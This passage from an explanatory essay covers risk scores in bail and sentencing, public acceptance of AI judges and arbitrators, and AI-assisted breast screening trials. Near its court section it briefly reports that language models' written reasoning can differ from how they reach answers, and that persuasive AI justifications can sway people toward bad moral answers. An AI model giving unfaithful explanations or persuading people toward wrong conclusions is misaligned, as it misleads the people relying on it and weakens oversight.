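They estimated that following the algorithm could cut crime, which here mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or let the city jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. Strict judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk instead of choosing the next riskiest defendants. Judges also seemed to give the current charge too much weight. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges did, much as Dawes had found with other experts.

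One objection is that a judge who releases a risky defendant may have predicted the risk correctly but cared about something else. A UChicago Crime Lab (2024) report tested this on the New York data with a method by the economist Ashesh Rambachan. The method tests whether any set of preferences, combined with accurate predictions and some private information, could explain a judge's decisions. Rambachan found that the decisions of at least 20% of judges could not be explained this way. Replacing judges with an algorithm only where they made these systematic mistakes improved outcomes, but the case for replacing them everywhere depended on how one weighed jail against missed court dates. This is much weaker evidence against judges than the headline figures suggest, although the 20% is a minimum and the true share could be higher.

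### Judges who disagree with the score

The New York figures describe what would happen if courts always followed an algorithm. When a judge is given a risk score, the judge still makes the decision, which can be quite different from the algorithm's.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, which introduced risk scores in the early 2000s for sentencing rather than bail. One aim was to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. People who scored just below a cut-off were recommended for an alternative to incarceration. They were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups were otherwise nearly identical, so the score evidently influenced judges. But fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative avoided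 incarceration. Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the change, and found no net effect on incarceration of nonviolent offenders and no robust evidence of less reoffending. Judges seemed to use the score less over time.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they received higher risk scores, but judges have long been more lenient with them because they consider them less to blame. If judges had followed every recommendation, young offenders' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders. It actually rose by 4. These overrides were mistakes if the aim was to act on predicted risk, but they may well have been right as a matter of just punishment. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following every recommendation would have reduced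 incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

Bail is a cleaner test because the law gives the judge fewer aims. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest. They examined 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020, which the court had assigned more or less at random among 62 judges. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

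A judge might override the score only because they want to release more people than its designers did. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had if it released the same share of defendants. They addressed the selective-labels problem by measuring how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges and extrapolating that trend to a judge who would release everyone.

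They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, so complementarity is possible here. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 69% of the judges would have done better by releasing people at random, though that estimate has a wide margin of error.

For defendants with similar records, the better judges overrode the score about as often as the others, but they made better use of facts that the score left out. When asked what mattered in setting bail, they said they put more weight than other judges on mental health, drug use and money. The weaker judges said they put more weight on demographic facts such as race, and in their decisions they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another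 defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

A court would have trouble identifying which judges to let override the risk score and which to restrain. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges did well, although former police officers were less likely to. Judges who did well in the first half of the period tended to do well in the second, but Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are mostly too imprecise to grade individual judges.

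### The Dane County trial

The strongest design is a randomized trial, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi know of only one in a working court. In Dane County, the court official deciding on bail saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of cases. The official chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment in advance. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed the first 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

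Randomization gets around the problem of selective labels. The researchers could count the people who offended after receiving a signature bond, but not those who received cash bail and would have behaved well without it. Because cases were assigned at random, the two halves of the trial should contain about the same number of people who would behave well without cash bail. If one half has more of these people among those given a signature bond, it must have fewer among those given cash bail. The total is unknown, but it cancels out when one half is subtracted from the other.

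Seeing the PSA made little difference. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the PSA and 69.9% without it. The judge set cash bail about a quarter of the time either way. Decisions with the PSA were not significantly more accurate for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests, either overall or within separate groups of men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants.

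The PSA never decided a case alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate the best and worst results it might have produced. Even so, it would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge, especially on non-white defendants. The same was true of Llama 3, a language model from 2024, when they gave it the same facts. Llama 3 is now old, so this is weak evidence about current models.

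This seems to contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm. However, the two studies used different tools and judges, and they asked different questions. Angelova and colleagues fixed the share of people released and compared how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants. The Dane County analysis evaluated the PSA's recommendations as they stood, which were for cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the judge's decisions. A harsh cut-off produces needless bail even if the ranking is good. A county could keep the score and move the cut-off, which may be a better remedy than asking judges to override the recommendations so often.

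Another weakness of the trial is that the same judge handled cases with and without the score. A judge who learns from the score may apply the lesson to later cases without one, which would hide some of the score's effect. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) find this weakness in many trials of this kind. An earlier analysis of the Dane County data looked for such spillover and found none, but the test may have been too weak to detect it.

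More favourable results mostly come from weaker study designs. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after it adopted the PSA, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges, according to MDRC. But the county changed other bail policies at the same time. A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending. However, the meta-analysis rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias.

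Scores may also change who takes the blame. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. A low score gives the judge some protection from blame. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 40% in borderline cases, and suggested that such recommendations give judges "reputational cover". This cover may well free judges to make decisions they already thought right, but it also weakens one reason for keeping a judge, which is that somebody should have to answer for the result.

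### Whether a score can be impartial

People who trust a score more than a judge often expect the score to treat everyone alike, and trust it for that reason. The best-known challenge to that expectation concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts have used for bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. As the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) recounts, COMPAS was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants overall. But among defendants with no new arrest, it had wrongly rated a far larger share of the Black defendants as high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race.

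Both statements can be true. The company was defending *calibration*, which means that in each group, about 60% of the people given a 60% risk reoffend. ProPublica was comparing error rates. For example, a score might have only two levels and be given to two groups of 1,000 people each, all of whom are released. In both groups, 60% of the people rated high risk and 20% of those rated low risk reoffend.

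| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 750 (450 reoffend) | 250 (150 reoffend) |
| Rated low risk | 250 (50 reoffend) | 750 (150 reoffend) |
| Share who reoffend | 50% | 30% |
| Rated high risk, among those who do not reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffend | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The score means the same thing for everybody, but a harmless person in group A is about four times as likely as one in group B to get a high rating. This is because more people in group A have high ratings, and 40% of those people are harmless.

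No cleverer score could avoid this. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *a* the average score of those who do, and *b* the average score of those who do not. If the score is calibrated, its average over the whole group equals *p*:

*p* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and therefore *b* / (1 − *a*) = *p* / (1 − *p*)

Now suppose the score treats harmless people the same in both groups, and reoffenders the same in both groups, so that each group has the same *a* and the same *b*. Then the left side is the same for both groups, but the right side is 1 for group A and about 0.43 for group B, so the equation cannot hold for both. The only exception is a perfect score, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, because the left side is then zero divided by zero and the rearranged equation no longer applies.

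A court could bring the error rates closer together by setting a higher cut-off for group A. It would then release one person and jail another who has the same chance of reoffending, because they belong to different groups. Many people would call that unfair too, and in the United States it might well be illegal.

Neither measure can detect a further problem, which is that the data record arrests rather than crimes. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have longer records and more new arrests for the same behaviour. A score can then be perfectly calibrated for arrests and still overstate how dangerous those residents are. This is less of a problem for missed court dates, because the court itself records them.

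### Whether judges are fairer

The equation applies to any forecaster, including a judge who never writes down a number, so judges cannot satisfy both measures either. They could still do better than a risk score on one of them.

Calibration is hard to test because judges do not state probabilities. Judges in New York and the mid-Atlantic city often ranked defendants badly, which gives little reason to expect good calibration. The evidence on error rates is mixed. Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who would have behaved equally well. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm, and these judges tended to be more accurate. In New York, the simulated algorithm reduced racial disparities and also reduced crime or jailing. In Dane County, the judge spared many non-white defendants a needless cash bail that they would have faced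 under the PSA.

Giving judges a risk score does not necessarily correct the judges' faults or the score's. Stevenson and Doleac found that racial disparities did not change across Virginia overall, but increased in the courts where the score had the most influence. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges were also more willing to overlook a high score if the defendant was white.

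The score has a clear advantage in consistency. In the mid-Atlantic city, some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%, so a defendant's freedom depended partly on which judge was on duty. A formula removes that element of chance, which makes decisions more impartial, though it doesn't settle which kind of equal treatment a court should want.

### A score that may inform but not determine

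American law has mostly dealt with these problems by leaving the final decision to the judge. The leading case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting that he denied taking part in. The sentencing judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores and sent him to prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, and that scores based on groups of offenders denied him an individual sentence.

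The court upheld the sentence but set conditions. A judge may consider a COMPAS score along with other evidence, but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. Reports that contain a score must include a warning to judges about its limits, including the secrecy of the method and the concern that it overstates the risk posed by minority offenders.

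In one sense courts respect this line, since judges who reject half of all recommendations to detain are not letting a score dictate the result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign of automation bias in the field studies, and the decline in Virginia suggests the opposite.

The line is much harder to draw in a single case. Information is useful only if it sometimes changes a decision, and whenever it does, it was decisive given everything else the judge knew. The Dane County official who faced a close call weighed both sides properly and then used the PSA to decide. The *Loomis* rule didn't apply to that bail hearing, but a sentencing judge can easily end up in the same position. For people near Virginia's cut-off, a point or so on the score meant a longer sentence. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release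 to detain. The recommendation therefore probably changed the outcome for roughly 14 in every 100 people at that boundary, though nobody can identify which people they were.

A judge may not know whether a risk score changed their decision. The judge who sentenced Loomis said that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. It may be true, but an appeal court has no way to check. Laboratory researchers can check whether advice changes people's predictions by asking for a prediction before and after showing it to them. In one such experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. A court could similarly require judges to write down a provisional decision before they see the score. That would leave a record of when they changed their minds after seeing it, though some judges would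 probably stick to their first decision to avoid appearing to defer to the score.

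## Court rulings: would people accept an AI judge?

Research on bail mostly measures how good the decisions are. But courts also need the people who lose to accept their rulings, because courts cannot send an officer to enforce every order to pay a debt or stay away from a neighbour.

### Why people accept a ruling against them

The American psychologist Tom Tyler and others have found that people are more likely to recognise a court's authority and accept its decision if they think it treated them fairly. The fairness of the process, as distinct from the result, is called *procedural justice*. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews this research.

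People want a chance to tell their side, which researchers call *voice*. They value it even when it has little influence on the result, because it shows that the court treats them as members of the community with a view worth hearing. This benefit disappears if they conclude that nobody listened. They also want the court to treat them with respect, which includes giving sincere and specific reasons, and to have a neutral judge who applies the same rules to everyone.

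In 1977 the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato speculated that computers might look more impartial than judges because they would give the same result on the same facts whatever the litigant's race or wealth, unless somebody programmed them to be biased. The dispute over COMPAS, software used in US courts to estimate the risk of reoffending, suggests that bias can also arise without anyone intending it.

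Human judges seem to have the advantage on voice and respect. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that courts differ from other ways of settling things because the parties can present proofs and reasoned arguments. On his view, a machine that cannot respond to reasons cannot judge a case. Current language models do respond to arguments, at least in the sense that a better argument can change their answer, so this requirement excludes fewer machines than it once did. But a litigant may still feel that nobody heard their argument.

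### The robot-court experiments

Chen and colleagues tested whether Americans would see an AI judge as less fair. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 people a short story about a man called John Smith, who loses his case in every version. In one, an arbitrator denies him a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says has a smudged lens. In another, a court refuses him bail on a drugs charge. In a third, he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller dies of a heart attack during his robbery.

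The researchers randomly varied three other things. The decision-maker was either an experienced human or an algorithm, and the story described both as highly competent. John either had a hearing or did not. If the algorithm held the hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. The decision-maker's reasoning was either easy to follow, like a flowchart anyone could rerun with different facts, or too complex to describe simply. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

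The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human on average. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points and an understandable decision by 0.31. The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. The gap was 0.58 points, or about a third of a standard deviation, and the benefits of a hearing and an understandable decision were 0.29 and 0.30. Average ratings in that experiment were:

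| | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Reasoning hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Reasoning easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 |

Neither a hearing nor an understandable decision closes the gap alone, but together they roughly offset it. An algorithm that gave John both did not score significantly lower than a human judge who gave him neither, a result Chen and colleagues call *algorithmic offsetting*. That human procedure is rather poor, although real courts sometimes offer little better, as the five-minute video hearings in the mid-Atlantic bail study show. A human judge who also provides both still scores higher than the algorithm.

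Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the benefit of a hearing before a human and the benefit of one before an algorithm. However, the estimated benefit was smaller with the algorithm in both experiments (0.13 points against 0.47 in the first, and 0.23 against 0.36 in the second), so the results do not establish that people value the two hearings equally.

Participants also rated how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, how well it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had a good opportunity to speak. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap in the second experiment, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12%, and the opportunity to speak for 2%. So people seem to have rated the algorithm lower mostly because they lacked functional trust in it, even though they had just read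 that it was very accurate. If so, a good public record could shrink the gap considerably.

These percentages depend on the strong assumption that no other attitude affected both the fairness ratings and the answers used to explain them, which the researchers could not check. Someone who dislikes the idea of an AI judge might rate it low on every question. The participants were also reading about a stranger's loss, and people may care more about being heard when they are the ones going to jail.

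### Moral decisions and moral rules

The aversion was larger when psychologists asked whether a machine should decide at all. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray described to 240 people a parole decision that would be made by either a committee or a supercomputer called CompNet. On a five-point scale of acceptability, the committee averaged 3.42 and CompNet 1.80. The description may have biased the answers, since it listed the prisoner's remorse and victims' emotional testimony among the things to consider.

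Bigman and Gray proposed that people object because they think a moral decision requires a full human mind, with both *agency* (the capacity to think and plan) and *experience* (the capacity to feel things such as pain, fear and compassion). Participants rated CompNet as having moderate agency (2.73, against 3.88 for the committee) but almost no experience (1.20, against 3.70). Both differences helped explain statistically why participants found the machine less acceptable.

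A more direct test gave this explanation only mixed support. The researchers had 240 people listen to a medical computer that would decide whether an injured child should have risky surgery. The computer either said in a flat voice that it had no emotions or said in an expressive voice that it did. People rated the expressive computer's capacity to feel higher (1.95 versus 1.14), but they were not significantly more willing to let it decide. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings also unsettles people, which may have cancelled out the benefit.

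Fear of bad results does not fully explain the aversion either. Even when participants read that the surgery had succeeded, they found a computer's making the decision less acceptable than a doctor's making it (2.71 against 3.43). In that study, agency helped explain the difference but experience did not. This is closer to the robot-court results, because a judge who cannot think things through is presumably not thorough. The two sets of studies suggest that people are put off by doubts about a machine's thinking at least as much as by its lack of compassion.

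Evidence that a computer was more skilled made it more acceptable only when people could compare it with a doctor. When the doctor and the computer both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. But when each participant judged only one decision-maker, a 95% success rate did not make the computer significantly more acceptable than a 75% rate. A defendant in court also faces only one judge and has no way to compare.

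Most participants were willing to have the computer advise the doctor. When asked who should decide on the surgery, 64 of 100 chose the doctor with advice from the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer alone.

Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* that such studies cover only one kind of moral work, deciding what is right. Another kind is *moral compliance*, which means upholding a rule that others have already settled. For example, an AI system that checks a clothing company's suppliers for forced labour does not have to decide whether forced labour is wrong. Across five studies, people rated AI more favourably than humans in compliance roles because they thought the humans might have ulterior motives, such as pleasing the sales department, and the AI would not.

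Judges make moral judgements and also check compliance with rules. Choosing between five and fifteen years for manslaughter requires moral judgement, whereas John's camera dispute was almost purely about compliance, since both sides agreed that a smudge would entitle him to a refund. Even so, participants in the robot-court study rated the human about 0.35 points fairer than the AI in the camera case and 0.56 points fairer in the manslaughter case, and the difference between those gaps was not statistically significant. The most likely reason is that nothing in the camera story suggested that the arbitrator was biased. An AI's neutrality matters most to people who suspect the human of bias, for example when an arbitrator gets regular work from one of the parties.

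The way an AI system reasons also matters to people. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose among three equally accurate kinds of AI, or to state no preference. The first could not explain itself accurately, the second explained itself accurately but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and the third was supposed to reason like "a thoughtful, informed person". A clear majority chose the third kind in 5 of 16 areas, including bail eligibility and advice on moral dilemmas. The third kind was described in more flattering terms than the others, and the sample was small. Still, the result is some evidence that an accurate explanation is not enough for many people if the reasoning does not resemble a person's.

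### Explanations and the wish to appeal

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026. One group got an explanation of how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

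The researchers measured *cognitive trust*, which is confidence that the process is reliable, and *affective trust*, which is emotional confidence in it. These correspond roughly to functional and relational trust. On a seven-point scale, an explanation raised cognitive trust from 2.82 to 4.22 and affective trust from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Both scores are above the middle of the scale, so on average people who got an explanation still leaned towards appealing.

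The feeling of being respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This is compatible with the robot-court study, where voice explained almost none of the gap between human and machine, because the Dublin researchers were asking why explanations work, while Chen and colleagues were asking why people prefer human judges. A court can show respect by explaining itself whether a person or a machine produced the ruling, so respect could matter a great deal without giving human judges much of an advantage.

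Fewer appeals save money, but courts also find their mistakes through appeals. Suppose that 100 people lose their cases, 20 of them wrongly, and half of each group would appeal. If an explanation persuades a fifth of those appellants to give up, regardless of whether the ruling was right, the court avoids eight appeals against correct rulings but also loses two of the ten against mistaken ones. A good explanation should reassure people who lost for sound reasons and show the others where the mistake is, such as a payment that the system credited to the wrong account. The best measure of an explanation is therefore how well it helps people tell a mistaken ruling from a correct one, not how much it reduces appeals overall.

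### An AI arbitrator with a human reviewer

A hybrid system already drafts binding decisions in arbitration, where the parties to a dispute agree to let a private arbitrator decide it instead of a court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, the largest American provider, opened an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The association trained the system on its own past construction decisions and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Both parties have to agree to use it.

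The parties submit their arguments and evidence, and the system summarises each side's claims. The parties then check the summary and can correct it. According to the law firm Dechert, a specially trained human arbitrator then considers the summary and the parties' comments, has the system produce a legal analysis and a draft award, revises the draft, and issues the final award. The arbitrator is responsible for the result.

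Checking the summary gives parties a modest form of voice. Parties rarely find out before a ruling whether a human arbitrator has understood their argument, but here they can correct any misunderstanding first. This may even be better than John's hearing before the algorithm, because he could not tell how the computer had interpreted his words.

The arbitrator's review of the draft is harder to assess. In the American Arbitration Association's *Faster. Better. Smarter*, a speaker explains that the system has already "reasoned its way through the evidence" by the time the arbitrator reads the draft and decides whether to adjust it. A reasoned draft is probably harder to resist than a risk score, because it gives arguments as well as an answer. As with judges and risk scores, writing down a provisional view before seeing the system's output would help.

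There is little evidence yet of how well the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator works. The association's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, repeats these figures but reports that the system had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both parties must consent to its use. The savings therefore look like projections. In May 2026 the system still handled only two-party, documents-only construction cases, though Quinn Emanuel expected it to expand to other kinds of cases later in the year.

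The slow start is a useful check on the survey results, because people risk nothing by telling a researcher that an AI judge seems fair, whereas a builder who is owed money has to choose the system and persuade an opponent to choose it too. More use may bring more trust. In the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), arbitration professionals who regularly use AI reported more trust in it than those who do not. But people who already trust a tool are also more likely to use it, and the association has a product to promote.

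The human signature matters legally as well as psychologically. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* quotes an expert who doubts that American courts would enforce an award that no human had signed off on. But a signature may not be enough. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports a Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI, and notes that this is hard to detect when the text contains no obvious errors, such as invented cases. A reviewer who never read a draft can issue the same award as one who agreed with it after careful thought.

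### Whether acceptance shows that a ruling is legitimate

Calling an institution legitimate can mean that people accept its authority or that it deserves their acceptance. Research on procedural justice measures whether people accept it. Chen and colleagues warn that people can accept a court that doesn't deserve it, because a government could design an AI court to seem fair, with long hearings that change nothing and soothing but untrue explanations.

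Reasons can make people more willing to accept bad answers. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) presented moral dilemmas to 165 people in Russia, some of whom first heard answers from what they thought was an AI system. The answers were actually recordings, and most went against accepted moral norms. Participants moved further towards these answers when they also heard a sentence or two of philosophical justification than when they heard the answer alone. With reasons, the supposed AI influenced participants about as much as six people who all gave the same bad answer. The dilemmas were not court cases and nobody lost anything, but a litigant with less time and knowledge than the court may be at least as easy to persuade.

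The danger is greater if the explanation does not describe how the system reached its answer. Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that the reasoning language models write out often differs from the computation behind their answers. Human judges can also give reasons they thought of after deciding. But a system that can produce a fluent, respectful and specific justification for either side of a case makes it much easier to win undeserved acceptance.

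Acceptance still matters, because a court that most people consider unfair will have trouble getting them to obey it, and a complaint from the losing side is often the first sign that a procedure has gone wrong. But acceptance is much stronger evidence that a ruling deserves respect when the people who accept the ruling know how the court reached it and could have found out if it was wrong.

In one respect, this is easier to establish with a machine, because an auditor can run the program on the same case with and without the defendant's testimony, or with a defendant of another race, and compare the results. A judge who heard the case again with such a change couldn't be expected to give an independent answer. If John's statement about the camera doesn't change the outcome in any of a thousand similar cases, his hearing was a sham, even if it felt fair to him.

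## Breast screening: radiologists and software share the reading

A woman who goes for breast screening rarely meets the people who decide whether she needs more tests. A radiographer takes X-rays of her breasts, called mammograms, and radiologists read them later. Unlike a defendant, she has no case to argue. She wants the readers to find any cancer without raising a false alarm, so her trust in them is mostly functional. Researchers can also check the readers' work, because many missed cancers are diagnosed within a few years.

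European programmes normally use *double reading*. Two radiologists examine each mammogram independently, and a consensus meeting or a third reader can settle difficult cases and disagreements. The second radiologist catches some cancers that the first overlooks. But Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that a second reading doubles the labour in a job where nearly every result is normal, and that many countries are short of breast radiologists.

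Software can help in at least three ways, according to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. It can replace one of the two radiologists, sort mammograms by risk so that only some get two readers, or advise the radiologist on every image. Sorting by risk is a way of dividing the cases, but in breast screening so far, a radiologist has usually still looked at every mammogram, and the software has decided only how many radiologists look at each one.

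### How the MASAI trial divided the work

The best evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in southwest Sweden. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure. Half the women, chosen at random, had standard double reading. For the other half, the reading went as follows:

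1. Software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer.
2. Mammograms that scored 9 or less went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two.
3. The radiologist could see the score, but read the image before switching on the software's marks. These highlighted suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.
4. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her for tests, or referred her case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

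The software also flagged the riskiest mammograms, meant to be about the top 1%, as "extra high risk". Radiologists had instructions to recall women with flagged mammograms unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Sixteen radiologists read the mammograms, and rolled a die before each session to decide which half of the trial to work on.

The table combines figures from Hernström and colleagues with the final results. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, and Lund University summarised them in *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

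| | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Interval cancers* are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years if no round followed. *Sensitivity* is the share of all known cancers that screening found. With software, screening found 338 of 420, and the other 82 were interval cancers. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom the readers cleared.

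The radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with the software and found 76 more cancers, an increase of 29%. They recalled 83 more women but raised only seven more false alarms.

Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating those burdens patients without benefiting them. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The number of cases of the least aggressive grade of the main in situ type did not increase, which suggests that many of the extra cancers were worth finding.

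The interval cancers are a harder test. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have appeared before the next round, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers, but there were only 11 fewer. Allowing for chance, most of the rest would probably have been caught at the next round or never have mattered. The higher sensitivity doesn't show which, because a harmless cancer adds to the 338 just as a dangerous one does. Comparing how many cancers each group has at the next round would help.

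### What a non-inferior result establishes

MASAI mainly tested whether halving most of the reading would cause more cancers to be missed. It was a *non-inferiority trial*, in which researchers decide beforehand how much worse a new method could acceptably be, then check whether the data rule out anything worse. The MASAI researchers set this margin at 20%, so they had to show that the interval cancer rate with software was less than 1.20 times the rate without it.

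The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is just below the 1.20 limit, so the software-supported method passed. But the range also includes 1, which would mean no difference, and the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Based on the figures in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the best estimate is 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, with a plausible range from 70 fewer to 28 more.

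The trial therefore gives good evidence that the new method doesn't miss many more cancers, but doesn't establish that it misses fewer. Lund University's announcement was subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", which matches the count, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance.

Statistics also can't determine the right margin. Twenty per cent more interval cancers would be about 35 more per 100,000 women. Some people would accept that risk to free nearly half of radiologists' reading time for patients who already have symptoms, and others would not. The trial's results make the choice easier, since sensitivity rose by a statistically significant amount, but the trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

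MASAI also used one brand of software and one make of X-ray machine, in a region that recalls few women. Results from routine use elsewhere are similar. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens after the programme brought in AI, and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study was randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gains.

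### When radiologists overrule the software

MASAI compared radiologists who used the software with radiologists who didn't. It had no group in which the software decided by itself, so it can't directly show complementarity. The 655 cases that the software flagged as "extra high risk" give a clue. Radiologists were told to recall all of these except the obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9%, overriding the software about 400 times.

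Most of these overrides seem to have been right. The whole software group had only 82 interval cancers, so even if all of them had been among those 400 women, about 320 would not have been diagnosed with cancer before the next round. Recalling all 400 would have increased recalls by more than a third. By contrast, overrides by the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city mostly made the results worse.

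Feedback is one likely reason for the difference. When radiologists recall a woman, tests soon show whether she has cancer, and Hernström and colleagues think this may have taught the radiologists when to trust the software. The gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women but 29% in the full trial. Trust that grows this way is at least partly calibrated, but radiologists get no such prompt feedback about the women they clear.

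### Advice on every image

Giving a radiologist AI advice on every mammogram saves little labour. In a test that the European Society of Breast Imaging describes in *ESR Essentials*, such advice improved accuracy modestly, raising sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%, but reading took about two and a half minutes with or without it.

Radiologists don't always improve even that much. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Nikhil Agarwal and Tobias Salz and two colleagues asked professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's estimates and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average. The estimates helped when the AI's predictions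 were confident and did harm when they were uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' diagnoses.

The radiologists had good advice from the AI and useful information of their own, but did no better with the AI than without it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight relative to their own. They also treated those estimates as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same image.

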